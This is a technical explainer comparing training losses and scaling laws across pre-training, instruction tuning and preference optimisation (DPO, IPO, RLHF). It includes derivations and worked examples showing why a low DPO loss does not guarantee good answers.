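# Training Loss and Model Performance: Scaling Laws in Pre-training and Instruction Tuning Compared with Preference Optimisation

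## The losses, the scaling laws and the claim that separates them

A large language model is a neural network that, given the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, to lower a number called the loss. Every training run produces a loss with almost no extra work. Checking whether the model has become more useful requires benchmarks, paid raters or a second model acting as judge, so developers want to know how reliably they can infer usefulness from the loss.

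In pre-training, the first stage, loss falls predictably as developers use more computing power (compute), and models with a lower loss are usually more capable. A later stage trains the model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied one popular family of methods for this later stage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and found almost no relation between the loss and the quality of the models' answers. They contrasted this with what others had observed in earlier stages of training.

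### Next-token prediction, cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token. The model has three predictions to make: "really" after "I", "like" after "I really", and "chocolate" after "I really like". Suppose also that it gives these three words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of those numbers are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.39. That average is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ predicted tokens,

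$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually comes at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that spread its bets evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

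Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the example it is $e^{1.39}$, or about 4, so the model did as well as one that split its probability evenly between four tokens at every step. Because the exponential function is increasing, perplexity and cross-entropy rank any set of models in the same order. Many charts plot "log-perplexity", which is the cross-entropy loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats perplexity and cross-entropy as equivalent and argues that AI developers should adopt them as a common measure for comparing models and informing shared safety standards.

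Two models' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, tokenized in the same way. The average also weights all tokens equally, so a comma counts as much as the digit that makes a sum right or wrong. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by improving at things of no practical value. Raschka notes that loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well it still correlates with perceived real-world performance.

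### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts a quantity such as loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. The best-known ones come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They have the form of a power law,

$$L(X) = \left(\frac{X_c}{X}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $X$ is the thing that grows (parameters, tokens or compute) and $X_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the researchers fit to their results. Each doubling of $X$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$. For model size Kaplan and colleagues put that factor at 0.95, so that doubling the number of parameters took about 5 per cent off the loss. A textbook treatment, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), draws the same moral for data: a doubling buys a few per cent, and each further doubling costs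 twice as much as the last.

A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so a laboratory can train a series of small models and extend the line to estimate the loss that a model a hundred times larger should reach, before paying to train it. However, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their formulas, and five years later *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear. The line must also flatten eventually, because natural language contains some unpredictability that no model can remove.

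Researchers now also use "scaling law" for other fitted curves. The scaling laws in the title of the 2024 paper on direct alignment relate the quality of a model's answers to how far training has moved the model from its starting point, rather than relating loss to compute.

### The usual order of training

Pre-training uses large amounts of raw text, such as web pages, books and computer code, and its loss is the cross-entropy over all the tokens of that text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, the model may answer it or continue with more questions, since lists of questions also appear on the web.

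Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues training the model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss has the same form as in pre-training, but developers usually average it over the answer tokens alone. A low loss means that the model assigns a high probability to the exact wording of the answers in the dataset. Assigning a high probability to equally good answers in different words does not lower the loss. According to *Lecture 1* of an online course on post-training (everything after pre-training), this stage teaches the model the question-and-answer format, and often teaches it to repeat particular sequences of tokens.

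Training on preferences comes after that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of the full sequence, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a base model. It used written demonstrations of the desired behaviour, covering about 13,000 prompts, for supervised fine-tuning. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from the team's models, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, the language model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the language model to raise the scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback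 (RLHF).

Much of the attention in 2025 and 2026 went to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method that uses problems whose answers a program can check, for instance in mathematics or coding. The result of the check replaces the reward model's score. Training optimises the average reward on the model's own attempts, with no dataset of correct wordings to match. According to Raschka, pre-training gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

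### The losses for preferences

A preference dataset, $\mathcal{D}$, consists of triples: a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the rater preferred, and the answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. To turn such choices into a loss, most methods borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the two scores:

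$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is better than", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when the gap is 1, and 95 per cent when the gap is 3.

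A reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, learns these scores from the dataset by minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of triples in $\mathcal{D}$ and $i$ numbers them. This is a cross-entropy as well, which can cause confusion. Its subject is a guess between two options, namely which answer the rater chose, whereas the pre-training loss concerns a guess among tens of thousands of tokens. A reward model that gives both answers the same score every time has a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. One that is confident and right about every pair comes close to zero.

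Reinforcement learning then looks for a language model that earns high scores without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole answer $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ means that the model writes the answers itself. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the two:

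$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model would seldom write. It is not strictly a distance, since swapping the two models changes the result. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises it. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a certain kind of answer, and its scores become unreliable on answers unlike those.

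Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model on the preference pairs with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(m_i),\qquad m_i = s_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i}).$$

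The formula differs from the reward-model loss only in replacing the learned score $r_\phi(x,y)$ with the implicit reward $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable training has made an answer, on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by $\beta$. The margin, $m_i$, is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69 whatever the data. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the margin becomes 1 and the loss for that pair falls to 0.31.

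The loss would also be 0.31 if the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected answer's by 15. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of the same course that the DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Lambert also explains that $\beta$ still controls how far the model can drift from the reference, with larger values keeping it closer.

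Rafailov and colleagues in 2024 grouped DPO and many related methods as direct alignment algorithms. The three they tested each minimise the average of a function $g$ of the margin $m$. DPO has $g(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the margin widens, but more and more slowly. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) has $g(m) = (m-1)^2$, which is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises again beyond it. SLiC has $g(m) = \max(0, 1-m)$, which falls to zero at a margin of 1 and stays there.

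These methods remain in use, mostly in models with published weights. Lambert reports that Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, were trained with DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and that Liquid AI's LFM2 was trained with a variant of DPO before a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the resources for methods that can produce better models.

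### Measures of performance

Researchers usually compute the loss on both the training examples and examples kept out of training. The loss on the held-out examples, called the validation loss, helps them detect memorisation, but they still compute it on existing text, without having the model generate anything. The held-out data consists of documents for a base model, answers for an instruction-tuned model, and preference pairs for a DPO model.

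Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. It suits mathematics and multiple choice but is little help for summaries or advice, where many answers are acceptable and some are better than others. For those tasks, researchers use the win rate, which is how often a judge, either a person or another model, prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. In the 2024 experiments on direct alignment, the judge was GPT-4 and the baseline was the summary included in the dataset. A win rate means little unless the judge and baseline are stated, and win rates against different baselines are not comparable.

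Preference accuracy, which is easily confused with win rate, is the share of held-out pairs on which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. The reward can come from a separate model or, as in DPO, from the language model's own probabilities. With DPO, a pair counts as correct when its margin is above zero. Preference accuracy therefore measures how well a model ranks existing answers, while win rate measures the quality of the answers it writes. The definitions allow a language model to rank answers well but write poor ones.

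### The claim

Rafailov and colleagues compared preference accuracy with win rate in section 3.4 of their NeurIPS 2024 paper. They saw "little to no correlation" for DPO and SLiC, and a weak positive relation for IPO, which they attributed entirely to differences in model size. They added that the loss behaved much as the accuracy did, "contrary to observations in supervised pre-training and instruction tuning". They are more guarded in the caption to their charts, where they say only that the training statistics lack a strong relationship with performance.

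They cited only Kaplan and colleagues for the contrast, and that source supports much less than the sentence claims. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from scratch on web pages and related their loss to model size, data and compute. They did no instruction tuning and did not compare loss with benchmark scores or judged answers. They often wrote about "performance", but measured it mainly by cross-entropy loss, so a hurried reader could take their curves as evidence that lower loss brings better results. Their discussion left for future research "whether continued improvement on the loss translates into improvement on relevant language tasks".

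The contrast may still be true, but it needs support from other sources, and the work cited for the half about instruction tuning does not support that half. It also helps to separate three links that the phrase "loss tracks performance" combines.

One question is whether a formula relating compute to loss, fitted to small training runs, predicts the loss of larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues answered this for pre-training, and the same question applies to any later stage that has a loss.

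Another link runs from a model's loss to that same model's performance. Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper found this link missing in direct alignment, but the result depends heavily on which models are compared. Studies of pre-training tend to compare models of vastly different sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also varied $\beta$, the method and the length of training, and what little correlation IPO showed came from the larger models both fitting the pairs better and writing better summaries. A loss can thus distinguish large models from small ones without helping anyone choose between two training runs of the same model. Comparing a correlation across sizes in pre-training with a correlation within one size in preference optimisation would exaggerate the difference between the stages.

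The remaining link is between the loss at one stage and performance after a later one. This link is the main reason developers track pre-training loss, since few of their users ever use a base model. It can fail even where the other two hold. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The two models share an architecture, so by the scaling laws the smaller one must have had the higher loss after pre-training. Training on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, and then on preferences, more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size.

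## Mathematical analysis: what a low loss guarantees under each objective

Only a model that matches the distribution of the text minimises cross-entropy. But many different models minimise DPO and related preference losses equally well, including some that generate mostly nonsense.

### Cross-entropy as entropy plus a distance

Take a context $s$, such as the words "The food was". Let $p^*(w\mid s)$ be the true probability that the next token is $w$, and let $p(w\mid s)$ be the model's probability. The expected loss at that position is

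$$-\sum_w p^*(w\mid s)\log p(w\mid s) = \underbrace{-\sum_w p^*(w\mid s)\log p^*(w\mid s)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_w p^*(w\mid s)\log\frac{p^*(w\mid s)}{p(w\mid s)}}_{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[p^*\|\,p]}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is and doesn't depend on the model. The other term, the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The true distribution is therefore the unique minimiser for every context that occurs in the text, as *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) points out.

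Suppose that the next word is "delicious" 50 per cent of the time, "expensive" 30 per cent and "bland" 20 per cent. The entropy is 1.03 nats, and no model can have a lower expected loss. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent has an expected loss of 1.12 nats, while one that assigns each word a third has a loss of 1.10. The first model ranks the words correctly, but its loss is slightly higher because it is overconfident.

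When two models predict the same text with the same tokeniser, the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences from the true distribution, because the entropy term cancels. A single loss is harder to interpret. Nobody knows the entropy of natural language, so a loss of 2.0 could be close to the lowest possible loss or far above it. The loss also depends on the tokeniser, which determines the number of tokens over which it is averaged. If two models give a 1,000-word text the same total log-probability of −3,000, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses are 2.31 and 3.00.

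A model's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability it gives to text that never occurs leaves less for text that does. In instruction tuning, a low loss therefore guarantees a minimum probability of a good answer. Suppose that every answer the dataset's writers would give to a prompt is in some set of good answers. If the model's loss, summed over the tokens of an answer, is on average $\epsilon$ above the minimum, then the model's own answer is in that set with probability at least $e^{-\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 90 per cent. But the excess loss adds up over tokens, so an excess of only 0.01 per token over a 200-token answer makes $\epsilon = 2$ and lowers the guarantee to 14 per cent.

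The guarantee also covers only imitation. If the writers make mistakes in 5 per cent of their answers, so does the model with the lowest possible loss. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues gave this as a reason for preference training, arguing that a model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of people share without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject.

### From excess loss to performance on a task

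Saunshi and colleagues studied how much a low pre-training loss guarantees about a downstream task. They chose text classification because many classification tasks can be framed as sentence completion. To decide whether a film review is positive, one can append "This movie is" and compare the model's probabilities for "good" and "bad". More generally, a classifier can give each word in the vocabulary a weight, such as a positive one for "good" and a negative one for "boring", and add up the weighted probabilities.

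They proved that the classification loss on a task $\mathcal{T}$ satisfies

$$\ell_{\mathcal{T}} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's excess loss, its cross-entropy minus the minimum. The constant $\tau$ is the classification loss achievable with the true next-word probabilities and weights no larger than $B$. The constant $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the pre-training text covers the task. Every text must be at least $\gamma$ times as common in pre-training as in the task.

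The proof has three steps. First, the extra classification loss is at most the root-mean-square error in the classifier's output. Second, the mean squared error over the task's texts is at most $1/\gamma$ times its mean over all pre-training text. Third, the squared error in each context is at most $2B^2$ times the model's excess loss in that context. This last step follows from Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL distance to bound differences in probability.

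The bound formalises the intuition that better language models are more useful, but it is weak. With $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, an excess loss of 0.005 adds at most 0.1 to the classification loss. If the task's texts make up a thousandth of the pre-training data, the same excess loss gives a bound of more than 3. By comparison, a classifier that ignores its input can achieve 1 on the hinge loss, one of the measures the theorem covers. Bringing the bound back to 0.1 would require an excess loss of 0.000005.

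The guarantee is weak because the loss is an average. Saunshi and colleagues note that a model could be perfect on 99.9 per cent of the corpus and make all its errors on the 0.1 per cent that matters, where its excess loss would be 1,000 times the average. Errors can also be concentrated within a single text. If a 200-token solution to an arithmetic problem has an average excess loss of 0.01 per token, all of it could fall on one decisive digit, reducing the model's probability for that digit from 100 to 14 per cent. Saunshi and colleagues expect errors to be more evenly spread in practice and prove a tighter bound for that case.

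Because the result is an upper bound, it also doesn't rank models. A model with an excess loss of 0.02 may still do better at a given task than one with 0.01. The sentence-completion premise held up well in the paper's experiments. A linear classifier labelled film reviews with 82.6 per cent accuracy and news topics with 83.8 per cent, using only the probabilities that a small GPT-2 model gave to at most 30 relevant words. With the model's full internal features, it reached 87.5 and 90.7 per cent.

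### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback: a high reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL distance from the reference model. Both terms are averages over the model's own answers. For a single prompt, which the formulas below leave out for brevity, they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

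The right-hand side resembles a KL distance, except that the denominators don't add up to one over all answers. Dividing them by their sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, produces a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

and turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*] + \beta\log Z$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the model in training, the objective is highest when the KL distance is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal model thus takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

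Nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Call the first term $s^*(y)$; it is the implicit reward of the answer under the ideal model. The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and only the gap between two rewards counts in the Bradley-Terry model, so it cancels:

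$$p(y_w\succ y_l) = \sigma\big(s^*(y_w) - s^*(y_l)\big).$$

The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fit its parameters to maximise the probability of the observed preferences. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset. Cancelling $Z$ keeps DPO's compute requirements low, but it also removes the only term that involved answers outside the pair.

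### What the DPO loss measures

A DPO run starts at a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 100 billion, and regardless of its quality, because the loss measures only how the model has changed since training began. A reference model that already prefers the right answers therefore does not start with a lower loss. In pre-training, a better model has a lower loss from the first measurement.

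Training can raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and still leave the rejected answer more likely. If the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected answer 0.4, and training moves these to 0.15 and 0.3, the margin is positive. The pair therefore counts as correct in the preference accuracy, although the model is still twice as likely to write the rejected answer.

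The loss also depends on $\beta$. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.069 and the loss is 0.659, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the same model has a loss of 0.535. To reach a margin of 1, the relative probability must rise by a factor of about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. Losses at different $\beta$ are comparable as measures of how well the model predicts raters' choices, since $\sigma(m)$ is a predicted probability in each case, but not as measures of how the language model has changed. Preference accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the margin is positive, so differences in $\beta$ can't fully explain why Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper found no relation between accuracy and win rate either.

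The most serious limitation comes from the loss's dependence on the margin alone. Imagine a prompt with three possible answers, one preferred, one rejected and one gibberish, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, two very different models have the same DPO loss:

| Probabilities (preferred, rejected, gibberish) | DPO loss | Cross-entropy on the preferred answer | KL distance from the reference |
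|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Model A: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.659 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Model B: 0.02, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.659 | 3.91 | 1.43 |

Both models make the preferred answer twice as likely as the rejected one, where the reference model made them equally likely, but Model B writes gibberish 97 per cent of the time. Cross-entropy on the preferred answer and KL divergence both easily distinguish the two models. The IPO and SLiC losses do not, because they also depend only on the margin.

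Each model is also the exact optimum of the original objective for some set of rewards. Model A is optimal if the rewards of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and the gibberish are 0.04, −0.03 and −0.07, and model B is optimal if they are −0.30, −0.37 and 0.16. The preferred answer's reward is 0.07 higher than the rejected answer's in both sets. The gibberish, which no rater compared with another answer, has the lowest reward in the first set and the highest in the second.

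### Why preference data leaves the solution open

Rafailov and colleagues gave a general version of this argument in 2024. They assign a coordinate to each combination of prompt and answer and represent a model by the vector $u$ of its log-probabilities minus those of the reference. Each comparison becomes a row $q_i$ with $+1$ at the preferred answer, $-1$ at the rejected answer and zeros elsewhere, so the margin is $\beta q_i^\top u$. Stacking the rows gives a matrix $Q$ with one row per comparison and one column per combination of prompt and answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, so $Q$ has far more columns than rows. Its rank is therefore too low to determine $u$, and many changes to $u$ leave every margin, and hence the loss, unchanged.

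Their Proposition 1 states that the loss has infinitely many minima that place probability on answers outside the data if two conditions hold. First, the null space of $Q$ (the set of changes that leave all margins unchanged) includes a change that affects only answers in the data. Second, each prompt has at least one answer outside the data. The proof takes one minimum, lowers the log-probabilities of some answers in the data without changing the margins, and moves the freed probability to answers outside the data.

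Their example has a single prompt with three answers and two contradictory judgements, $y_1 \succ y_2$ and $y_2 \succ y_1$. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equal. They count every model that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probabilities as a minimiser, including $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$.

This is nearly right, but equal probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$ minimise the loss only if the reference also made them equal; otherwise the model has to keep the reference's ratio. The point $(0, 0, 1)$ isn't a minimiser, because the margin there is the difference between two infinite quantities, so the loss is undefined. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that under the Bradley-Terry model a minimiser must give some probability to every compared answer that the reference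 could write. The correction makes little practical difference. A model with probabilities of 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.999998 has a loss of 0.693, the lowest possible for these data, and almost always writes $y_3$.

Any preference dataset meets the null-space condition, since adding the same amount to the log-probability of every compared answer to a prompt changes none of the margins. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition the harder of the two and suggest conflicting preferences as a way to meet it. Conflicting preferences matter instead because they give the DPO loss a minimum at a finite margin. With the single judgement $y_1 \succ y_2$, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin widens. A model that gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.001, $y_2$ a probability of 0 and $y_3$ a probability of 0.999 has a DPO loss of zero, but its cross-entropy on the preferred answer is 6.9.

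Kim and colleagues' simpler statement of the general rule is that one can take any minimiser, multiply the probabilities of all compared answers to a prompt by a common factor, distribute the remaining probability among the other answers in any way, and still have a minimiser. Model B comes from model A in this way, with a factor of 1/30. Cross-entropy also leaves a gap, since it doesn't constrain a model on prompts outside the data, but on prompts in the data it penalises any loss of probability from the recorded answers.

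### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Even for answers that raters did compare, the KL penalty in DPO can fail. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a case where raters always prefer one of two answers. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a 100 per cent preference only with an infinite gap in reward. This gap outweighs any finite penalty, so the optimal model never writes the rejected answer, however large $\beta$ is.

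For less extreme preferences, the derivation above gives the strength of the effect. If raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an 80 per cent preference multiplies the ratio by $4^{10}$, or about a million, and a 99 per cent preference multiplies it by about $10^{20}$. Azar and colleagues stress that the problem is worse with small datasets. If each pair has just one judgement, every observed preference is 100 per cent, even where a larger panel would have split 80 to 20. The lowest loss then requires the model to give the rejected answer zero probability, and only early stopping or some other restraint outside the loss prevents this.

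Azar et al. (2023) suggest that a separate reward model happens to help keep the policy close to the reference model. In practice, developers regularise reward models, so they underfit the data and assign finite scores even when preferences are unanimous. The KL penalty can then counterbalance these scores. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this protection.

IPO is their remedy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO both in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which has no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability $p$ itself, which can't exceed 1, minus $\tau$ times the KL distance. The resulting loss for a pair is

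$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$. With $\beta = 2\tau$ this is the loss $(m-1)^2$, up to a constant factor. Training thus aims for a fixed value of $h$, and a stronger penalty means a smaller one. With two answers, a reference that makes them equally likely and a unanimous preference, the optimal IPO model chooses the preferred answer 62 per cent of the time for $\tau = 1$ and 99 per cent for $\tau = 0.1$. DPO leads to 100 per cent in both cases. Azar and colleagues also trained a toy model with three answers for 18,000 steps on a consistent ranking. DPO converged to the top answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO kept some probability on the others when the penalty was strong.

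The IPO loss rises when a margin overshoots its target, so a low IPO loss, unlike a low DPO loss, means that the margins are close to their target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the squared term with keeping the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to its value in the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that both probabilities can still move far from their reference values without changing that ratio. Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO solution is unique if the comparisons cover every answer that the reference model can write. In an appendix, they give an example with three answers in which the solution is not unique because one answer never appears in a comparison. Models A and B in the table both have an IPO loss of 0.87.

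### What a reward model's loss guarantees

A reward model's loss is a sound measure of how well it predicts comparisons. If raters prefer one answer with probability $\eta$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected loss is again an entropy plus a KL divergence, this time between two distributions over two outcomes, and it is lowest at $q = \eta$. The entropy now reflects disagreement among raters. Where they split 80 to 20, the best possible loss is 0.50, so a reward model with that loss may be perfect.

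Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a standard theorem that uses the loss to bound preference accuracy. If $\mathcal{L}$ is a predictor's expected loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest that any predictor can achieve, its preference accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$. With an excess loss of 0.01, the shortfall is at most 14 percentage points, and with 0.0001 it is at most 1.4 points. The theorem applies to both reward models and DPO's implicit rewards. Wills and colleagues state that preference accuracy doesn't establish the quality of a model's answers.

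Increasing a model's size won't always bring its loss down to $\mathcal{L}^*$. A method that gives each answer a single score implies that the log-odds of preference add up. If raters choose A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, they should choose A over C with odds of 9 to 1. If they do so with odds of only 3 to 1, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the raters' ranking is consistent. Some of the loss then comes from the form of the model, and adding parameters or data won't remove it.

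All these guarantees apply only to pairs drawn from the same source as the training data. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores whatever the language model now writes, and training favours the answers with the highest scores, including those scored too high by mistake. Suppose a reward model gives all answers the same score except for one odd kind, which it scores 10 points too high, and the reference model writes this kind one time in a thousand. Only about one held-out pair in 500 would contain such an answer, so the error would add at most 0.02 to the reward model's loss and take at most 0.2 percentage points off its accuracy. Yet by the formula for $\pi^*$, with $\beta = 1$, the optimal language model would write the odd kind 96 per cent of the time.

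Reinforcement learning nevertheless has a safeguard that DPO lacks, because it applies the KL penalty to answers the model has just written. A model like B in the table would incur the penalty every time it wrote gibberish. In DPO, Lambert explains, the dataset and $\beta$ determine the final KL distance in advance. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a related theorem by Song and colleagues: methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs need data covering the answers of every model they might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best model's answers. The safeguard is only partial, since according to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), over-optimisation makes both DPO and PPO with a fixed preference dataset generally need more data than the best possible method would.

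### The loss printed during reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a common choice for problems with checkable answers) also print a number called the loss. Leaving aside PPO's limits on the size of each update, and any KL penalty, it has the form

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\,A_i,$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the $N$ answers $y_i$. The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better an answer scored than expected. Programmers choose this surrogate loss because, at the current parameters, its slope points in the direction that improves the average reward. Its value has no such meaning.

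GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting advantages add up to zero within the group. At the start of an update the probability ratios are all 1, so if every answer has equal weight, the loss is zero whether two of eight answers are correct or six.

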